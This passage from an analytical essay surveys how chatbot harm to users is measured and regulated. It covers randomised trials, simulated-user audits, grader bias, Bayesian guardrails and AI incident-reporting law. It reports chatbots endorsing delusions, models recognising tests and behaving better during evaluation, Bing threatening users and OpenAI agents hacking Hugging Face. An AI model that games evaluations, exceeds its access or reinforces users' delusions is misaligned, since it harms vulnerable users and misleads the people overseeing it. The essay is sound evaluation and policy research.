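The participants in the sycophancy, feed and relationship-seeking trials gave informed consent, and ethics boards approved the studies. Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants throughout the month. An internal ethics board reviewed Google DeepMind's personalisation study. Afterwards, the researchers told participants, including those who had dropped out, which group they had been in and what the study was for, and let them ask for their data to be deleted. But these were paid volunteers, and asking three million users individually for consent would be much harder.

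Companies already run A/B tests on people who have only accepted the terms of service. If a company can give an untested version to a billion people without asking, it would be odd to require individual consent before it keeps 800,000 of them on the current version. The holdback group faces no new risk, and the comparison may protect everyone else. The case for requiring consent is stronger in the first stage, when 1.65 million people try the new version. A notice and an easy way to opt out seem like a minimum, with extra care for children and people in crisis.

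This argument works only if the company does not know which version is better. If it has good evidence that an update prevents suicides, it should give the update to everyone, even though it will never learn exactly how many lives the update saved. It also should not assign people to a version it believes is harmful, which is why Mehta and colleagues ruled out an experiment on delusions. Trials are therefore best suited to ordinary updates that a company expects to be harmless and is about to release anyway.

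A developer needs more permission to collect data about users' lives than to change their chatbot. Someone who accepts an update has not agreed to let the developer look up their hospital visits. The developer would have to ask for survey answers and health records, and many people would refuse. If it asks first and then randomly assigns the versions among the people who agree, the comparison will be fair, but the results may not apply to those who refused.

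## Tests with simulated users

Simulated users let a developer test a chatbot that it believes would be too harmful to try on people. The simulated user is usually another language model, instructed to play someone vulnerable, and it talks with the chatbot for several turns. Clinicians or a third model then grade the chatbot's replies. A team can run hundreds of these conversations before release and repeat them with the same characters whenever the chatbot changes. But these tests measure a hazard, so they are evidence about harm only if the chatbots that do badly in them also leave more people worse off.

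### Playing a vulnerable user

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) audited nine chatbots in 810 conversations. They created 30 characters by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a distorted belief or help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every character. The researchers instructed it to stay in character and lead the chatbot into a clinically relevant failure, without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. It ended each conversation when it judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. Each character talked with each chatbot three times, and Anthropic models graded the replies for 13 kinds of risk.

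The chatbots behaved worst with characters prone to psychosis or mania, and significantly better with a mentally healthy character who wanted the same things. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. The simulated user's persistence probably explains part of this increase, but a test of single messages would have missed the increase.

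Simulation also allows experiments that would be unethical with people. The team replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on a ten-point scale.

These scores don't measure how often the chatbot harms people, because the 30 characters count equally, however common such people are, and each is trying to make the chatbot fail.

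### Replaying real conversations

A model playing a psychotic patient may not write much like a real patient. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, avoided this by using chat logs donated by people who had experienced delusions. They cut the transcripts of 18 people into stretches of up to 20 messages and filtered them for 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. Eight researchers then read the candidates and kept up to 50 for each behaviour. This produced 677 test histories, 589 of them unique because some were used for more than one behaviour.

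For each message the user had sent, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 graded. Each test used the original transcript, so the model's replies never affected what the user wrote.

| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
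| Building a relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Every tested model did better than the original replies on these four measures, including GPT-4o, which had written nearly two thirds of those replies. The researchers had picked stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly, and the same model will often do better on a second try by chance alone. The first column therefore exaggerates progress. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 under the same test is fairer and still shows a large improvement. However, the original chatbots may also have had features that the test left out, such as memory of earlier conversations. If those features made the chatbots behave worse, GPT-5.4 may do worse in real use than in the test.

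Results for other models show why a single overall score would be a bad idea. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, gave delusional replies only about 13% of the time. But it discouraged violence or self-harm in 5.0% of the replies checked for this, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots and 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The main test uses short histories partly because the team could not reliably anonymise long ones. The test also replays users' messages unchanged, so someone who might have calmed down or logged off after a better reply carries on as if they had never read it.

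### Users who are too easy or too stubborn

A simulated user can react to a chatbot's replies, so it is better suited to testing how a relationship develops. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots reinforce parasocial behaviour, in which a user treats the chatbot as a person, becomes attached to it or depends on it. Claude Sonnet 4 played four characters, including Ray, a 58-year-old widower who starts with small talk. The character gradually escalated one of these behaviours in some conversations, all three in others, and none in a control condition. The team ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight chatbots. Two models graded every reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the behaviour.

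According to the main grader, six of the eight chatbots were significantly more reinforcing when the character escalated all three behaviours than in the control condition. The two exceptions were Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash told Ray, "You aren't just a session of data to me."

The simulated user was told to keep escalating when the chatbot pushed back, never to have a moment of insight, and not to write anything too long or articulate for the character. The first two instructions address a weakness in such tests. *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that simulated patients can be too cooperative and improve too quickly, which inflates a chatbot's score. But a character who can never change his mind makes the score too low, because the chatbot gets no credit for a reply that would have persuaded a real person to call an old friend.

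Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured such errors by comparing simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the same retail tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

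Simulated users with psychosis are harder to check. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate the exchanges, and they judged that 44% read like genuine ones and another 36% were broadly plausible. These ratings are encouraging, but a conversation can look genuine even if few patients would ever have it.

### What counts as a bad reply

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, used scripts instead of a simulated user that reacts. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most of them three turns long and the rest a single message. They also edited a list of criteria for a good final reply to each one, and gave each criterion a weight. Three models voted on whether a reply met each criterion:

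score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the 25 models, at 88.4%, and the median score was 71.4%. Models missed at least one recommended step for getting the user help in 35.3% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. Nix (2026) reported in TIME that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources" (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*).

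This makes the failure sound worse than it was. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77.0%. It offered no such route in only 5.5%, or about 2% of the conversations where it recognised the crisis. In most of the rest, its advice was incomplete or too general, which is a different problem from offering no help but can still matter to someone in danger.

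The scores also favour long replies. The top model's typical reply was 747 words, more than twice the norm, and a simple adjustment for length dropped the model to seventh place. A long reply can include more of the recommended steps, but a person in crisis may not read it all.

Even clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is. In the DistressBench study, their agreement on individual criteria was fairly good (a kappa of 0.64). When they labelled each turn of a conversation separately, agreement was barely better than chance (0.03), and the team withdrew that analysis. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians' ratings of the same reply had a correlation of only 0.41. The correlation between a clinician's rating and the model's was 0.49, so the model was about as good a grader as another clinician, but the clinicians themselves did not agree closely. Averaging over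 hundreds of replies removes random disagreement, but not a bias that all the graders share.

The choice of grading model can also change the conclusions. In CoMPASS, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a score of 0 to 52.4% of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to 8.9%. The two models ranked the chatbots almost identically, but the worst chatbot's score was 7.1 times the best one's under Claude's grading and 2.4 times under GPT-5.2's. Their grades also led to different conclusions in 10 of the 24 main comparisons between one kind of escalation and the control condition. Singh and colleagues therefore trust the ranking but not the size of the differences. They had no human raters to check which model was right.

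A grader may also favour its own company's chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score in the audit, 1.02 on a scale where 1 is the minimum, when Claude models played the user and graded the conversations. When GPT-5 did both instead, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that this is still below the runner-up's 3.02, but that score came from the Claude graders. A fair comparison would use GPT-5 as both user and grader for every chatbot.

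Agreement between separate tests is more convincing. Grok models had the worst overall scores in the audit and in CoMPASS, and in DelusionEval a Grok model did worst on delusions, relationships and facilitating harm. These tests used different users and partly different graders, so the difference in how the chatbots behave is probably real.

### Recognising the test or training for it

A chatbot that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Neither Weilnhammer and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues found a chatbot that said it suspected a test, but a model could respond to signs of one without mentioning them. DelusionEval may contain such signs even though its conversations are real. To protect participants, the researchers replaced names with fictional full names, some with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

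A developer can check whether a model recognises tests by asking it to sort test conversations from real ones that users have agreed to share. If the model does no better than chance, it is unlikely to have scored well by recognising the test. The developer can also compare the test results with how often the same behaviour appears in live traffic, which OpenAI already estimates with classifiers.

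Training on a test can make its scores misleading too. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private, so they can catch a model that has memorised the public half. This won't catch a model that has learned to include a crisis line and a safety plan in every reply to a sad message, because that habit also scores well on the private half. Varying the test more widely would help. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that changing the format of medical questions can alter how often the same models misjudge urgency.

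### High scores without better decisions

Medical advice also provides the clearest warning that a chatbot's test score may not carry over to its users. Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute led a randomised trial in which members of the public read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man's sudden severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Digital Watch's *Study questions reliability of AI medical guidance* reports that the trial used ten scenarios and three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. A control group used any other sources they liked.

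Among the trial's 1,298 participants, those who used a chatbot identified the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the same models working alone identified it in 94.9%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that the chatbot users chose the right action less than 44% of the time, no better than the control group.

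University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three problems in the conversations: people often didn't know which details the chatbot needed, small changes in the wording of a question produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that people struggled to tell apart. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some people also misunderstood or ignored the chatbot's suggestions.

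Harm should be measured against the control group, not the models working alone, so the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% doesn't measure it. The participants weren't ill, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But the trial shows that a model can score almost perfectly on its own without improving what people decide.

A simulated patient might not have exposed this problem. A model playing the man with the headache has the whole scenario in its instructions and can describe it clearly, whereas a frightened person may leave out the most important symptom. Simulated tests can also overstate harm, since a chatbot that scores badly may do little damage if people ignore its worst replies.

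### Checking scores against outcomes

A developer could find out whether its test scores predict harm by combining the tests with a randomised release. Suppose it has six versions of a chatbot, all of which it considers safe enough to release. It scores each one and records the predicted order, from best to worst for users. It then randomly assigns consenting users to the versions and, three months later, measures outcomes outside the chat, such as loneliness, sleep and hospital visits. *SymptomAI* (2026) showed that randomising users among several versions is practical by assigning 13,917 people to five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot through the Fitbit app, though it was studying the quality of the chatbot's diagnoses.

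Six versions can be ranked in 720 orders. Only 20 of these have at most two pairs of versions the wrong way round compared with the prediction, so worthless scores would come this close by luck 2.8% of the time. With three versions, even a perfect match would happen by luck one time in six.

The study must also be large enough to detect small differences. Suppose the best and worst versions differ by 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness, with the others evenly spaced between them. Each version is then 0.02 from the next, and reliably telling two neighbours apart would take about 39,000 people per version. Testing whether loneliness falls as scores improve takes far fewer, because it uses all six versions at once. For an 80% chance of detecting the trend at the usual significance level:

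people per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.02² × 17.5) ≈ 1,120

The 17.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the six positions from their midpoint.

A trend would not prove that the tested behaviour caused the difference, because a newer version that scores better might also be more useful in other ways. The developer could instead make several versions of one model that differ mainly in that behaviour, as Kirk and colleagues did by making Llama warmer or colder. In their trial, warmth increased attachment without measurably changing emotional health, so a test like CoMPASS might predict attachment but not emotional health, at least in the short run.

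Versions safe enough to release may all have similar scores, which makes it harder to tell whether the scores predict anything. The study also can't show what would happen with a version too dangerous to release. A test built around psychosis needs to be checked among people prone to psychosis, but a developer should be most reluctant to experiment on them.

If the developer later trains the system on the test, the scores may no longer predict outcomes, so the developer should repeat the study with versions trained that way.

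## Whether guardrails should rest on science, law or both

If developers and regulators cannot tell when a chatbot harms people, developers cannot reliably obey a law against such harm and regulators cannot enforce it. But both can check whether a developer has filed a risk assessment, so the law may end up rewarding good paperwork. Michigan's fraud-detection system followed a formal procedure, yet the state later reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone.

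Scientific guardrails are safeguards that take effect when measured or estimated harm crosses a limit. Examples include a threshold for stopping a trial and a program that blocks an AI system's risky actions. Regulatory guardrails are duties, bans or procedures that the law imposes whether or not anyone has measured harm. A law can combine the two, for example by requiring a developer to withdraw an update if a randomised trial shows that it raises hospital visits by more than a fixed amount.

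### Testing an AI system like a car

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety tests for cars and medicines, which politicians often cite as a model for testing AI, are not comparable because they rely on a theory of cause and effect. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 35 mph, engineers can infer that it will protect them in slower crashes, because less deceleration means less force. No comparable theory links a language model's answers on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to its answers on other questions.

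Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing all requests with that word. It might then answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb". The researchers propose requiring human oversight wherever a malfunction would be serious, even if the system scores well, and warning labels for uses such as games and spam filters.

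The argument is strong against relying on a fixed test before release. But the claim that nobody can be certain "to any extent" about how such a model will behave is too strong, because random sampling can limit the plausible rate of dangerous replies without a theory of what causes them. If an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from last week and finds no dangerous replies, then by the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate for that week was below about 0.3%. The estimate goes out of date when the model or its users change, which is a reason to keep measuring after release.

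Human oversight needs testing too. Doctors could overrule the health program that predicted costs, but they corrected little of its bias. Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger describe a related problem in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology). The "measurement trap" is Goodhart's law applied to oversight. Companies and their models learn what evaluators look for, so the scores improve without the product becoming safer. Volkswagen did this deliberately with software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. An AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

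They also write that models adapt immediately, during the evaluation. This is an exaggeration, since a test does not normally change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model adapts to the test in the developer's next round of training, so a regulator has some time to notice and replace the test.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger recommend using several measures that constrain one another, having independent reviewers check whether each still measures what it should, and letting every major evaluation expire unless someone revalidates it. They would apply the same scrutiny to monitoring after release. These rules are sensible, but revalidating a safety score requires data on what happened to users, without which reviewers can only compare one proxy with another.

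### A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action just before an AI system takes it, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

The true probability of harm depends on how the world works, which nobody fully knows. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging their predictions could let the others outweigh the member who is right. Using the most pessimistic prediction would be safe, but a single member with an implausible theory could then block everything. They propose using the prediction of the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

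Plausibility comes from Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the data then raise or lower it:

posterior probability of a theory ∝ prior probability × probability of the data if the theory is true

Suppose three theories make these predictions about a chatbot's planned reply:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the reply causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
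| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

The average harm probability, weighted by each theory's posterior probability, is 0.57%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would allow the reply. The cautious guardrail instead ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps.

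With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps B, because 9% is more than a twentieth of 99%, and drops C, because 1% is less than a twentieth of 100%. Its estimate is 2%, so it blocks the reply. With α = 0.005, it would also keep C and estimate 30%. With α = 0.2, it would keep only A and allow the reply.

Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. Let δ be the chance of failure that the developer will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step and for every action:

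P(harm | true theory, data) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory, data) among the theories kept

The proof uses the same kind of argument as the betting test for monitoring trials. When the data come from the true theory, there is at most a δ chance that the theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is greater than α. The posteriors of all theories add up to at most 1, so the guardrail then always keeps the true theory, and the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

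This holds even if each observation depends on earlier ones. For independent observations from an unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues prove that a simpler rule works given enough data: use the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. In the table, that theory is C, so the estimate would be 30%. The theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

### The exploding bandit

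To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options that give noisy rewards. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines how much reward each option tends to give, and the agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible strings as equally likely. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games for each setting.

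When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked little. In between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment shows no clear practical advantage for the cautious method. For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence in this game, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is so low that the guardrail would block almost everything.

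Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed when its threshold was 10%, because small risks add up. Twenty-five actions that each have a 10% risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A chatbot guardrail that allowed a 0.01% risk per reply could let through a risk of almost 10% over 1,000 replies. A guardrail that checks one reply at a time is poorly suited to a harm that builds up over months.

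The guarantee also fails if the prior gives the true theory no weight. In the game, the researchers could list every possibility, but nobody can list every way conversations affect people. If the true theory is missing, every theory on the list may underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues hope to relax this requirement. They also need ways to approximate the posteriors quickly and to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimate.

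Most importantly for detecting harm, the method depends on a definition of harm supplied from outside. It treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of data about it to future work. Counterfactual harm is especially difficult to handle this way. The trial results for the chatbot described earlier fit two theories equally well, one in which it harms nobody and one in which it harms a tenth of its users. No trial of that kind would make either theory more plausible relative to the other. A sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both and go on assuming that the chatbot harms 10% of people, even if it harms none.

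Regulators could still borrow the principle of judging a product by a cautious estimate. Suppose a trial with 1,000 people in each group records one suicide attempt in each. A rule that stops a launch only when harm is statistically significant would allow this one. A rule that requires the developer to show that the product doesn't raise the risk by 10% would not, because the result is compatible with a rise several times larger. When a trial is inconclusive, the choice of rule therefore determines whether users bear the risk or the developer has to gather more evidence before launching.

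### How much proof a rule should need

AI researchers disagree about how much evidence of risk policymakers should need before they act. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They set four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much risk AI adds, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint for which policies suit which conditions. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get.

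There is a good case for a high standard of evidence. Much of the early evidence about chatbots could have been confounded, so a legislature that acted on it might have restricted something that was not causing the harm. Such a rule could take away a service that helps some people, and repealing it could take years.

Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to study than others, and AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers. Casper and colleagues cite a doctor's 1965 testimony urging Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that it did not list. The complaint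 about disclosure is fair, but those ties don't make the article's argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection, incident reports and regular reports on how people use a system and what effects it has. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had adopted the goal of regular reports on use and effects.

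The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though, according to Casper and colleagues, they gave regulators no particular role in either. The remaining dispute is whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence now. Casper and colleagues have the better argument, because a high standard of proof is only fair if someone other than the company can collect the proof. But most of their 15 goals require documents, and a developer could meet several without finding out whether any user was worse off.

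### Leashes and recalls

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed rules are the wrong main tool because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Their example is a ban on using race as an input, which would not stop a program from discriminating by postcode.

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash. Under this approach, the law would require each company to write its own plan for finding possible harms, monitor for them, fix what it finds and document all this for regulators or auditors. A social media company, for instance, might have to give users ways to report harm. They would still allow a few fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as giving crisis-line details to someone who asks a chatbot how to hurt themselves.

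Similar laws reportedly reduced toxic air pollution and food poisoning, but researchers could establish this only because someone was counting emissions and illnesses. Nobody keeps such counts for most AI harms, so an inspector could judge whether a company's plan was thorough but not whether it worked. Companies that choose their own measures may also produce figures that nobody can compare.

Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, argues for stricter treatment of AI companions. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product operates within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report adverse effects and changes in use, such as in the hours people spend with the bot. A regulator could order a recall, which could be carried out by a remote software update. Bernstein regards proposed bans on companion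 bots for minors as recalls too, since a company could return with a safer design. She adds that delay is "not a neutral choice", because all users serve as the test population in the meantime.

She is right that releasing an untested companion to millions of people is an experiment, usually without a control group. But her claim that these products "demonstrably harm public health" goes beyond the evidence. Harm can be severe in individual cases, but trials and follow-up studies so far have mostly found small, mixed or uncertain average effects. A month-long trial could not show that a companion leaves teenagers' friendships intact, so her standard for approval might amount to a years-long ban.

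ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) objects that a ban would cut young people off from support that safe companions can provide at any hour. The think tank cites a survey in which 72% of young people had tried a companion, but this doesn't show that companions help them. The most useful part of Bernstein's proposal may be the reporting of hours, which would provide a denominator for harm rates.

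### What the present laws will reveal

The EU AI Act has some of the most demanding monitoring rules, but many do not apply yet. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that score loan applicants, to collect data on how they perform throughout their use. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths and violations of fundamental rights. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. The amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

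Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a type of system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, companies can keep selling it after that date without the new duties until they significantly change its design. AI companions are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these articles mostly won't apply to them.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to find out how often companies already do what the Act will require. They searched reports on 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database for signs of monitoring and found none in 77.1%. Outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents. Of the 24 that companies detected themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others.

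This last contrast is partly circular, because the researchers treated how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring. The incidents also happened before the duties applied, and news stories seldom describe a company's internal checks. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the public can rarely see monitoring than that companies don't do it.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). An early test came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

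Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the hack. Fischer and Presta say this is unclear, because the hack caused no death, injury or other harm that plainly fits the EU AI Act's definition. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

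In the United States, reporting depends largely on state law. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and allow 72 hours. All three laws use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, and Fischer and Presta find that no known case of an agent breaking out has clearly met it. California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the definition, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override the incident-reporting rules in all three states, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

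California and New York also require operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts by pointing users to help, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. As enacted in 2025, California's law requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because users are more distressed, because there are more users, or because the operator has become better at detecting distress.

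For researchers, the EU's Digital Services Act may be more useful than the AI Act, which gives them no comparable right to data. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their research must concern systemic risks, which include serious effects on mental well-being. These rules cover the largest social media feeds, but they cover a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine, or if it is part of a designated service.

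| Rule | Applies from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Performance data and documents; outcomes only if the provider's plan includes them |
| EU incident reports, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Counts of serious cases, without exposure |
| EU incident reports, most powerful models | Already applies | Counts of serious cases, without exposure |
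| California SB 53 | Already applies | Safety documents and very few incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Safety documents and probably very few incident reports |
| California and New York companion laws | Already apply | Documents; in California, also a count of crisis referrals |
| EU researcher access | October 2025 | Exposure and platform records; outcomes only if researchers collect them separately |

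None of these laws requires a company to find out whether its users are better or worse off than they would be without its product. Incident reports are still useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses such as preventing repeat incidents, revealing new risks and checking whether safeguards work, none of which requires knowing how often harm occurs. GovAI recommends extending the reports to near misses and to incidents during training and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. Those changes would improve the record of incidents such as agents breaking into computers, but the reports would still not show a slow rise in loneliness.

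### What companies would measure anyway

Companies measure what helps them improve, sell or defend a product. They count users, run A/B tests and track how often people return without needing a law to make them. Waymo publishes its mileage, which helps it show that its cars crash less than human drivers. OpenAI chose to publish the share of users with signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, but it has not committed to publishing comparable figures regularly.

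Companies are less likely to measure something when the results could only be bad news for them. The maker of the health program compared its scores with patients' illnesses only after outsiders contacted it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help the other side in court. A company that follows such advice has a reason not to look for harm. If every developer has to measure the same outcomes, none is put at a disadvantage by looking. GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report problems early and candidly.

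Bernstein argues that reporting would not be a great burden because companies already collect the data, which is true of hours of use. But a chatbot company generally doesn't know whether a user has lost a job or gone to hospital, so a law about outcomes would require new research. Only the largest companies have enough users to detect a small rise in a rare event, so it would make sense to require holdback groups only from companies above a certain number of users. Smaller developers could keep a random sample of conversations for independent raters, with users' permission.

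The law should also make companies register the outcomes and thresholds before launch and publish the results whatever they are.

### Rules that should not wait for proof

Some acts are wrong whether or not anyone has measured their effects. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Legislators could justify this ban without knowing how common depression is among victims. Similarly, Michigan should not have taken people's wages before anyone had checked the accusations against them, and it didn't need a study to know this.

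An easy precaution against a grave harm can also be worth taking before anyone has proved that it works. For example, giving crisis-line details to someone who mentions suicide adds only a few lines to a chatbot's reply, though nobody knows how many lives this saves.

The hardest rules to decide on are those that would take away something people value. Suppose that 10 million teenagers use a companion feature, and there is a 20% chance that it raises the yearly rate of some serious event from 0.10% to 0.11%, or 1,000 additional events a year. Each year of waiting then leads to 200 additional events on average, which is a strong reason not to wait ten years for perfect evidence. But if there is also a 20% chance that the feature prevents 1,000 events a year, the expected effect of banning it is zero. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to act early; there must also be some reason to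 think that harm is more likely or more serious than benefit, or that it would be harder to reverse.

Even a mild rule can be a mistake. New York requires a chatbot to remind users at least every three hours that it is not human. The State News (2026) reports that two researchers, Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, see too little evidence for requiring repeated reminders. A reminder could help someone who has started to believe that a chatbot is conscious, but it could also upset a lonely person.

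Legislators could write such a rule so that it requires a test of its own effects. New York could have companies randomly assign consenting adults to receive the reminder every hour, every three hours or only at the start of a conversation. The companies would then survey all of them, including those who leave, about loneliness and distress. If the rule also had an expiry date, the legislature would have to look at the results before renewing it.
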